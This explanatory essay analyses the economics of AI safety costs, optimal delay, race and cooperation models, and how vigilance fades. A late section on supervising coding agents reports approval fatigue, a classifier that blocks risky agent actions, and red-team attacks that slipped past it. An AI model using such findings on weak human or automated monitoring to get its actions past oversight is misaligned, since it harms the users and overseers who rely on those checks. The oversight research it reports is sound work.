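In the last column, the yearly risk starts at 0.2% and falls steadily, halving every decade. People might achieve this by learning to prevent lapses or to make them less dangerous. The yearly risks then add up to about 3% over all time, which is less than the risk from the ten-year window. So a permanent cost doesn't have to lead to catastrophe, as long as people keep getting better at the safety work.

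The example assumes that people repair each lapse within a year. If each lapse lasted five years, with a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the risk over a century would be a little over half instead of 18%. Noticing a lapse quickly can therefore matter as much as preventing one.

The window also has a weak point, because it assumes the risk is zero after ten years. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people have misjudged the exit and the danger continues at 1% a year after they stop paying. The total risk over the century is then about 20%, slightly higher than under the permanent rules. With these numbers, stopping after ten years is safer only if the chance of misjudging the exit is below about 16%.

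### What each kind of cost is worth in money

Economists compare payments at different times by discounting them, which means counting a future payment as less than the same payment today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a payment due in *t* years counts for e^(−0.03*t*) of its face value. A constant share *p* of income paid over *T* years then adds up to *p* × (1 − e^(−0.03*T*)) / 0.03, or *p* / 0.03 if the payments never end.

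If income stays level and the discount rate is 3%, giving up 1% of income forever costs 0.01 / 0.03, or a third of one year's income. Giving up 10% for ten years costs about 86% of a year's income. The permanent cost is lower, and would stay lower until it reached about 2.6% of income.

This result depends on how fast income grows, because a payment set as a fixed share of income grows with it. The table lists costs in years of today's income.

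| Yearly income growth | 1% forever | 10% for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If income grows by 3% a year or more, the permanent cost has no finite present value at this discount rate. Paying 1% forever therefore isn't automatically cheap, though that isn't necessarily a reason to refuse it, since the people paying would keep getting richer.

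If income stays level, the first hundred years account for 95% of the present value of the permanent cost, and all later years together add less than 2% of one year's income. Yet a lapse in year 150 would be as deadly as one in year 5. So a permanent cost can look very small in a budget, and the hard part is getting people to comply for so long.

### When to stop paying for delay

Delay is one temporary cost of AI safety. Waiting lowers the risk from AI but prolongs the world's exposure to other dangers, so the question is when to stop waiting.

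Let *P* be the probability that launching superintelligence at a given time would end in catastrophe, and *m* the yearly background risk from everything else. The chance of surviving *t* years of waiting and then a launch is e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*). If *P* falls more and more slowly, another year of waiting improves that chance until the yearly fall in *P* drops to *m* × (1 − *P*). Carlsmith points out that this reasoning holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the decision depends roughly on how fast the risk is falling.

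Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. When waiting is possible, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is short when safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and also when research moves very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

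Carlsmith thinks a few years of delay, and perhaps quite a bit more, would probably be worth it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a background risk of 0.75%. For civilisation, he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, or roughly 10% over a century. So delay is worth it as long as each year of it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

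The assumed background risk makes a big difference. Suppose that *P* starts at 50% and falls by a fifth of its value every year, and that a safe superintelligence would eliminate the background risk.

| Yearly background risk | What it represents | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | A constant death rate that gives people 40 more years | 7 years | 10% |
| 0.75% | The share of people who die each year now | 12 years | 3% |
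| 0.1% | Existential catastrophes unrelated to AI | 21 years | 0.4% |

Bostrom's simple models use the 2.5% rate, which is higher than the current death rate because the world's population is fairly young, so most of the deaths the rate accounts for are decades away. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is more realistic, which suggests his shortest delays are too short even for the people he is considering.

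The bigger disagreement is about whose interests count. Carlsmith calls leaving out future generations "a morally glaring omission". In a comment on the paper, Bostrom says its perspective isn't necessarily the one he would endorse all things considered, and in the preface he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk.

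Developers may also weigh their own survival more heavily than humanity's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the same trade-off, warns that selfish actors who value their own lives should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity. Such developers might therefore end a delay too early even if they agreed with everyone else about the danger.

Bostrom expects safety research to be fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress and then a long period in which little improves. On those assumptions, the best pause often lasts between several months and a few years.

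In a more complicated model, Bostrom lets developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, so the launch depends on test results instead of a fixed date. Bostrom warns that this works only if decision-makers act on the results.

Carlsmith agrees with Bostrom that it can be a mistake to demand near-certainty before ending a pause. If the remaining risk from AI is 1% and barely falling, waiting for a formal proof of safety could expose the world to more danger than it avoids. The background risk could also rise during the pause, for example if weaker AI systems make biological weapons easier to build.

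Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall. Gan models a regulator who has to choose rules without knowing this. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk under about 1% and to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the lab has 30 months in all.

In Gan's scenario, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling if nobody did any safety research. Bringing it under the ceiling would take at least 17 months even if the lab used all its computing power for safety research. If that research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could satisfy both promises.

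If the research is productive enough, the lab can concentrate on safety first and then follow its normal development path with the computing power it has gained by then. At the minimum productivity needed for this, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and aren't a forecast.

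### How much economists would spend, and for how long

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from how much governments already pay to save lives. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly income per person. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

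In his model, AI may cause extinction once, at the end of a dangerous period. His baseline is a 1% risk and a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best policy would be to spend 29.5% of output every year.

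Jones is unsure of his inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending heavily on safety therefore depends on the money being reasonably effective, and nobody has good evidence on how effective it is.

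The best yearly rate depends on how long the danger lasts. Discounting Jones's figures at 3% with level income gives the total cost.

| Length of dangerous period | Share of output each year | Total cost, in years of income |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.9% | 0.8 |
| 10 years | 15.8% | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 10.2% | 1.5 |

A longer period allows a lower rate of spending but costs more overall. Jones assumes that the danger ends and that spending stops with it, so we can't use his results to work out how much to spend on a danger that continues.

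In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate what share of consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to get the benefits of advanced AI without the risk of extinction. Even if that risk is only about 1%, the bottom of the range of expert estimates, the planner would give up at least 10%. At a 3% discount rate and with constant income, that is worth more than three years' income. This is the most the planner would pay for complete safety, which might cost much less.

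Growiec and Prettner also find that, in their baseline, a planner should develop the technology only if a one-off extinction risk is below 0.28%. Bostrom's 97% is much higher largely because he assumes that AI would give everyone centuries of additional life. The benefit in Growiec and Prettner's baseline is economic growth of 30% a year, and extra income matters less and less as people get richer. Jones had earlier found that large risks could be worth taking if AI lowered mortality.

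*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who repeatedly chooses between consumption and safety as technology improves. New technology makes the world more dangerous, but it also makes people richer. At first they are too poor to want to give up much for safety, so the risk rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls.

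Survival then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an additional dollar by more than half, the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the evidence favours the first case. With their example values, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%.

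The safety cost in this model never ends, and it grows as a share of income. With the same example values, the economy's potential consumption grows by 2% a year, but in the long run the share of it that people consume halves about every 58 years. Their consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, while the yearly risk halves only about every 170 years. Cotton-Barratt expects a much less demanding future, in which the cost of safety settles at a constant share of spending.

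Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that stopping technological progress would be a mistake, because if some risky technology already exists, the yearly risk would stay above zero forever and a catastrophe would eventually happen. In their example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because people spend less time in the dangerous period. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

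This is weaker evidence against slowing down AI than it may seem. The result is about speeding up all technology equally, and according to the 2024 paper, it may be better to support protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones. When the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than living with it, the effect of going faster is ambiguous. The result also assumes a planner who never lapses. If lapses added a constant risk of only 0.01% a year, the sum of the yearly risks would no longer be finite, and the 65% chance of surviving forever would fall to zero.

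### Whether the risk will fall at all

A temporary cost is so attractive if humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that it isn't well supported, and that without it, reducing existential risk is worth much less than many people think.

His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk. If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future is worth four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next one. If the risk instead drops to 0.1% a century after this one, the same cut is worth 20 centuries, or 200 times as much.

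Thorstad finds that even a permanent effort to lower the risk in every future century helps less than expected if the risk starts high. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth only about half a century. He also doubts that institutions founded today to reduce risk, or their successors, could still exist millions of years from now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is partly an answer to him, since it gives a reason for the risk to fall, which is that richer people will pay more for safety. But it shows only that a well-run civilisation could make the risk fall. Whether a real one would keep increasing its safety spending for centuries depends on politics and institutions, which the model doesn't cover.

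Thorstad's objection is strongest against people who justify safety spending by the enormous number of future lives it might save. It does little to weaken Jones's case, which puts no value on future generations. Even if the risk never fell, people alive today would have good reason to pay to survive the next ten years, but later generations would have to keep paying.

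## Whether competitors can keep paying

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has no rivals, so it can spend as much on safety as the danger warrants. But companies and countries compete, and the money, computing power and time they put into safety can't also be used to get ahead.

### Using up a lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Suppose it has a six-month lead, meaning its nearest rival needs six months to get where it is now, and it spends so much on safety that it moves 20% slower than its rivals. It loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after 6 / 0.2 = 30 months. The lead would last 25 years if the developer moved only 2% slower, and six months if it stopped completely.

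In all three cases the developer gives up the same six months of progress. A lead can cover a temporary cost if the total is no bigger than the lead, but a permanent cost will eventually use it up.

A high peak cost uses up a developer's lead quickly. In the invented example with three stages, the middle stage needed 60 of safety spending for every 100 of capability spending. A developer with a fixed budget would then move at 100/160, or 62.5%, of the speed of a rival that had the same budget and spent nothing on safety, so a six-month lead would last 16 months.

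Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. One cautious developer can do it without anyone's agreement, but only for as long as its lead lasts. That may not be long if everyone is racing, even if only to gain a lead they can burn later. A developer can also drop out of the race and do safety research for everybody's benefit, but the developers who stay in still pose the danger it wanted to avoid.

In a postscript to his Arbital essay, Christiano describes a case in which a short lead would make up for safe AI being less efficient, though he doesn't think this case is likely. If AI went from unimpressive to radically superhuman in days or weeks, the first developer might be able to take over the world in one week with unsafe AI, or in ten weeks with safe AI that was a tenth as efficient. With a lead of a little over nine weeks, the developer could use safe AI and still finish first.

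### A handicap that compounds

A safety cost can also slow a company's growth, in which case the company falls further behind its rivals every year. If it grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than they do, its size relative to theirs halves in about 35 years. If it grows 20 points more slowly, its relative size halves in about three and a half years.

A cost has this effect only if it comes out of money the company would have reinvested or drives customers away year after year. If it comes out of the owners' dividends, the company is less profitable but doesn't have to shrink.

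Temporary handicaps also have lasting effects. A company that grows 20 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals for three years falls to 55% of its former relative size, and it stays there after the cost ends unless it can then outgrow them. A 2-point handicap takes 30 years to have the same effect.

If half of an industry is careful and half is careless, and the careful half grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly, the careful companies will make up a third of the industry after 35 years and 12% after a century, even if no company changes its policy.

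In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom warned that evolution has no built-in tendency to produce what people value. He imagined a future in which minds run as software and can copy themselves, so the minds that earn the most multiply the fastest. Leisure, hobbies and even consciousness could then disappear if they cost more than they brought in, even if nobody wanted that. He thought that preventing this in the long run would take a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a widely shared moral code that could enforce itself. Bostrom was writing about human values, but the same argument applies to a permanent safety cost, which uses up resources without helping whoever bears it to grow.

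The argument doesn't apply to every safety cost. Selection can favour caution when careless companies suffer the consequences themselves, as an airline does when its planes crash and passengers go elsewhere, but not when a catastrophe would destroy careful and careless companies alike. A cost that every company has to bear doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage, so a law imposing it on all of them could protect careful companies without ending competition. Christiano expects that even without a law, many researchers would prefer projects they think benefit humanity, which would put unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage.

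### Models of a race

Economists and philosophers have also modelled how much safety competitors would choose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three obstacles to slowing down: developers discount future profits, they don't count the losses a disaster would cause others, and slowing down helps their rivals.

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

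A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

The three look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, where *s* is the safety level. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that value is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

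The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, skipping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability from the lowest possible level to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

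Less enmity lowers the risk in every case, and adding teams raises it in every case in this table. Raising μ would also lower the risk, because cutting corners would then matter less than skill.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the same lead would allow twice as much safety.

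Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made things worse in their model. But the teams in the model choose only once, so no team can react to what another does. When rivals can respond to each other, information can help them restrain themselves.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when computing power becomes more expensive. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

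*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β.

*X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the computing power it uses for safety and for performance, *p* is its performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The other letters are constants.

If the developers are identical, a higher price makes the world safer only when θ is greater than α/β. When α and β are both 0.5, for example, that threshold is 1. If cheaper computing then lets everyone use four times as much of it for both purposes, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29% when θ is 1.5 but rise by 41% when θ is 0.5.

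The condition matches one in Cotton-Barratt's model. To keep *s* constant while *X*ₚ doubles, a developer has to multiply *X*ₛ by 2 raised to the power θβ/α. Safety needs a growing share of the budget when that exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when θ is greater than α/β. So expensive computing would help while the required rate is rising, and might do harm once it is falling.

Jensen and colleagues also let the price of compute differ between developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as desired, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be safe without losing its lead. A small subsidy can make things worse. According to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety can be especially poor when one developer is only slightly ahead, since those behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. Even subsidising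 a cautious developer can backfire if it is only somewhat more cautious than its competitors, who may take more risks to keep up. Jensen thinks discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better than price changes alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round.

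The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they keep racing even though each expects to lose.

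### Agreements and end dates

Competitors who meet repeatedly may be able to keep paying because each can punish the other for stopping. Suppose two developers decide every year whether to pay for safety or skip it, and receive these payoffs:

| | Rival pays | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| You pay | 3 | 0 |
| You skip | 5 | 1 |

In any single year, each competitor does better by skipping the cost of safety, whatever the other does. But each gets only 1 if both skip, compared with 3 if both pay, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

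Now suppose the game never ends and each developer pays until the other skips, then skips forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Paying every year is worth 3/(1 − δ). Skipping brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Paying is at least as good when δ is one half or more.

This depends on how quickly each developer notices when the other skips paying. If noticing takes two years, the developer that skips collects 5 twice, so δ² must be at least one half and δ at least 0.71. A patient developer with a δ of 0.9 can be trusted to pay if its rival would notice within six years, but not if it would take seven.

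The agreement unravels if both developers know which year is its last. In that year, skipping can't endanger any future cooperation, so both skip. Both expect this the year before, so skipping then won't change what happens later, and they skip in that year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. With a δ of 0.9, an endless agreement would hold easily, but a ten-year one fails at the start if both developers reason this way.

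Competitors can thus bear a cost more easily if they know when it will end, but the known end date also makes an agreement to pay it harder to keep. Governments would face the same problem with a treaty that expired on a fixed date.

One remedy is to leave the end uncertain. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development is always the better choice for a player within a single round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players never know which round will be the last. An 80% chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.8, which would be enough in the example above. An agreement to pay for safety until researchers meet a stated condition could work the same way, unless everybody can see that the researchers are about to meet it.

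In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by keeping level with safety.

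Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 4%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow about 3 points a year faster, which is half the difference between 10 and 4. A firm that keeps pace with safety while its rival races gives up about 5 points of growth a year, half of 10. The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster from being ahead of safety, which this example keeps constant.

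| Yearly risk of disaster | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Both race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| 3% to 5% | Both racing and both pacing are stable |
| Above 5% | Both pacing is stable, and both racing isn't |

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, a lower risk would be enough to make them slow down.

In the middle range, fear of a future race keeps both firms pacing, so pacing depends on how soon each can see what the other is doing. A firm that races in secret can build up a lead before its rival finds out. With the 10% discount rate and 4% risk used above, pacing survives even if new models stay hidden for nine years. If the risk is 3.2%, pacing fails once the delay exceeds about 18 months. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest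 that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for firms that can only stop permanently. It finds that if the firms cannot see each other's progress clearly enough, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. With better monitoring, every race ends, but each firm would rather stop second.

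### Whether AI is a stag hunt

Many people who oppose slowing down treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma or an arms race, in which each side has to hurry whatever the other does. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes this in Time. In a classic arms race one side could in theory get ahead and win, but here the winner may be the AI itself, so a side can lose by rushing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace grants that developers are clearly moving fast, but she doubts that this serves even their selfish interests.

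Carlsmith thinks the situation may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit otherwise.

He imagines two countries, one of them yours. If yours builds superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the future. If the other country builds it alone, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise that country shapes the future. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise they share influence. To turn this into a game, suppose that a future your country shapes is worth 100 to you, a shared future 70, a future the other country shapes 40, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to build superintelligence first.

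| | Other country holds back | Other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

In a stag hunt, a country does best to rush if it expects the other to rush. If it expects the other to hold back, it does best to hold back too, and no treaty has to force it. The agreement in the prisoner's dilemma unravelled because both developers wanted to skip safety work in the final year. In a stag hunt, neither wants to skip it even then, as long as it expects the other to hold back.

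A different model gives a general rule for when this works. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher assumes that if nobody builds superintelligence nothing changes, that winning the race is as good as losing it is bad, and that the chance of doom is the same whoever builds. If the other side holds back, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below

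*W* / (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be. Above that level the race is a stag hunt, and below it a prisoner's dilemma. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 10%.

The rule explains some of the disagreement about slowing down. Hunter Ash, who opposes slowing down, argues that agreements can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a country that loses this race can't retaliate as it could with nuclear weapons. In the formula, the threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and lower if doom is worse. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold.

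Commenters on the post object that *W* could be enormous for a leader who hopes that superintelligence will prevent death from ageing. With Bostrom's figures for how much longer people might live, the line is at about 97%. A leader who thought only in these terms would therefore be tempted to rush at almost any level of risk.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that the incentives really do favour slowing down without enforcement. The numbers in his example show how it could fail:

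- Going slower might not buy much safety. Grace names this as one of the things that decide what kind of game it is. If neither country rushed and the chance of extinction were still above about 29%, rushing alone would be better than holding back together.
- A country might care too much about winning. If a shared future were worth less than about 56 to you instead of 70, you would do better by rushing whatever the other country did.
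- A country might not believe in the danger. If its leaders think that the chance of extinction is 5% whatever anyone does, rushing alone seems to be worth 95 to them and holding back together only 66.5. They would get the same 66.5 if both countries rushed, so they see nothing to gain from an agreement. Carlsmith regards an actor like this as worse than either game allows for, because it would rush regardless and wouldn't want a joint slowdown.

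Even if both countries see the danger and would rather hold back together, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. With the payoffs in the table, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that the other will. If there were five other countries, and any one of them rushing would leave it just as badly off, it would need to be about 89% sure of each. That is why Carlsmith worries about people who announce that their opponents will obviously defect, because such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

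## How vigilance fades when nothing goes wrong

Even a developer with no rivals might stop paying for safety because its precautions have worked. If precautions prevent every accident, nobody sees the danger, and the precautions start to look like waste. People then cut the budget or relax the rules. Most cuts don't cause an accident straight away, which seems to justify the next cut, until an accident reminds people of the danger. Vigilance decay is this gradual loss of attention, money and caution while no accident occurs, and it is one reason the yearly chance of a lapse might rise instead of staying constant.

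People can underestimate a danger after years without a disaster if they forget that precautions were reducing the risk. Suppose a manager initially thinks a technology is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year without precautions. Precautions remove 99% of that risk, and twenty years pass without a disaster. A manager who takes the precautions into account should still put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 49.5%, because twenty years without a disaster were very likely either way. A manager who forgets about the precautions will put it at about 11%.

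### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review for tank crew trainers. Later experimenters found the same decline in many other tasks.

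Tiredness only partly explains why vigilance fades. Psychologists distinguish between how well observers can tell a signal from the background and how much evidence they want before reporting one. In many of the experiments, people's ability to detect signals hardly changed, but they wanted more evidence as time passed, perhaps because they were learning how rare the signals were. People also missed more signals when signals were rarer, and those who had first practised with rare signals kept doing worse even after signals became common.

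Adjusting to rarity can be sensible. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, an observer should report a signal when the evidence favours it by more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where *p* is the probability of a signal. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and both mistakes cost the same, the evidence has to favour a signal by 999 to 1. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the observer should raise the alarm even when the evidence is about ten to one against. People who adjust to how rare a catastrophe is, and forget how bad it would be, will therefore ignore warnings that they should act on.

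Mackworth's subjects recovered with shorter shifts, breaks and feedback, but a government's attention over decades depends on much more than one person's alertness at a screen. People's adjustment to signals being rare is the part of his finding most likely to apply to governments as well.

Having a machine do the monitoring creates a different problem, because somebody has to monitor the machine. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of people who supervised automatic systems. People tended to check a system too little when other tasks competed for their attention, especially if it had been consistently reliable. This happened to both experts and novices, and simple practice didn't fix it. People also followed wrong advice from machines or overlooked problems that a machine hadn't flagged, and training and instructions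 didn't prevent that either.

### Supervising AI agents

Software developers now do this kind of supervision every day with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

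Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives two figures for how supervision changes with experience. A turn here is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with automatic approval of every action | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

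Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, which would explain why they seem to supervise less by the first figure and more by the second. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that 32% happened because the user wanted to supply technical context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone can interrupt for either reason without checking whether any action is safe. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

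Less supervision might also be a reasonable response to better agents. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their seven-hundredth session.

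Neither rate can show whether users would notice if the agent proposed a dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company tested this directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

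The decline resembles the one Mackworth found, but even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so boredom during the session can't be the main cause of the misses. The testers may have already had a habit of approving commands, or may have cared little about code that wasn't theirs. Developers protecting their own files might do better.

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default in its product. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look risky. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers had refused the commands the classifier missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 16 of them instead of six.

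Anthropic's records of real use suggest the same thing, although they are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are for harmless commands, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. When the agent asks them to approve a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they do pay attention when a question seems worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

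Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did so more often. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and have less patience for approval requests.

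In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of software practitioners said their attention to agents was limited or had declined. One person interviewed for the paper complained that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

Auto mode makes supervision less work and probably better, but whoever checks the classifier now has to stay vigilant. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier for two weeks, then used the successful attacks to strengthen it. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Somebody has to keep paying for tests like this as agents and attackers change, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that people will check a classifier less and less if it rarely seems to fail.

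### How organisations drift

Companies and agencies can become less careful even if every employee is alert. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured an organisation as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, more work than its staff can bear, and accidents. Managers push it away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes move it towards an accident, and people notice that boundary much less than the other two.

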